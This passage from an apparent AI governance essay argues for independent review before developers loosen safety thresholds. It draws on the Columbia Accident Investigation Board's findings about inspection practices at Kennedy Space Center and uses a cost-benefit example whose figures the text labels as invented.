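One objection to this rule is that developers chose many of their thresholds with little evidence, so the rule would make mistakes harder to correct. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes this kind of problem at the Kennedy Space Center, where nobody had to review the list of required government inspections regularly and NASA seemed reluctant to add or remove any. The list lacked many critical items and included redundant ones. The board wanted a more responsive way to add and delete inspections.

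The same investigation therefore supported both independent control over exceptions and easier correction of the rules. A rule for AI thresholds could combine the two. Developers could tighten a threshold immediately without approval. If they asked to loosen one, the reviewer would have to decide within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and publish the reasons. The reviewer would also examine every threshold twice a year and remove those that no longer served a purpose, without waiting for a developer to complain.

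Reviews would still delay releases, and whether the delays are worth it depends on the harm at stake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer makes ten requests, one of them unsound, and that each review delays a release at a cost of $50 million. The reviews cost $500 million in total. If the unsound change would cause an expected $5 billion of harm and the reviewer has an even chance of catching it, the reviews prevent $2.5 billion of harm on average. If the expected harm is only $500 million, they prevent $250 million and cost more than they save. The rule therefore makes sense for thresholds meant to prevent catastrophes, but not for every line of a company's safety policy.

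A more serious objection is that developers might respond by setting weak thresholds from the start. A company that knows it will struggle to loosen a rule has less reason to adopt a strict one. It could be allowed to label a new threshold as provisional and name a date when the reviewer would reconsider it using the evidence gathered by then. That would reduce the risk of trying a strict rule, but only minimum thresholds for all developers would remove the advantage of choosing a weak one.

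The reviewer would also need both the original test results and the developer's summary of them. At Kennedy Space Center, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting contractors' work and told them to get faults fixed without recording them. Inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections over two and a half years, a rate the board found improbably low. Anyone relying on those records would have concluded that the work was almost perfect.
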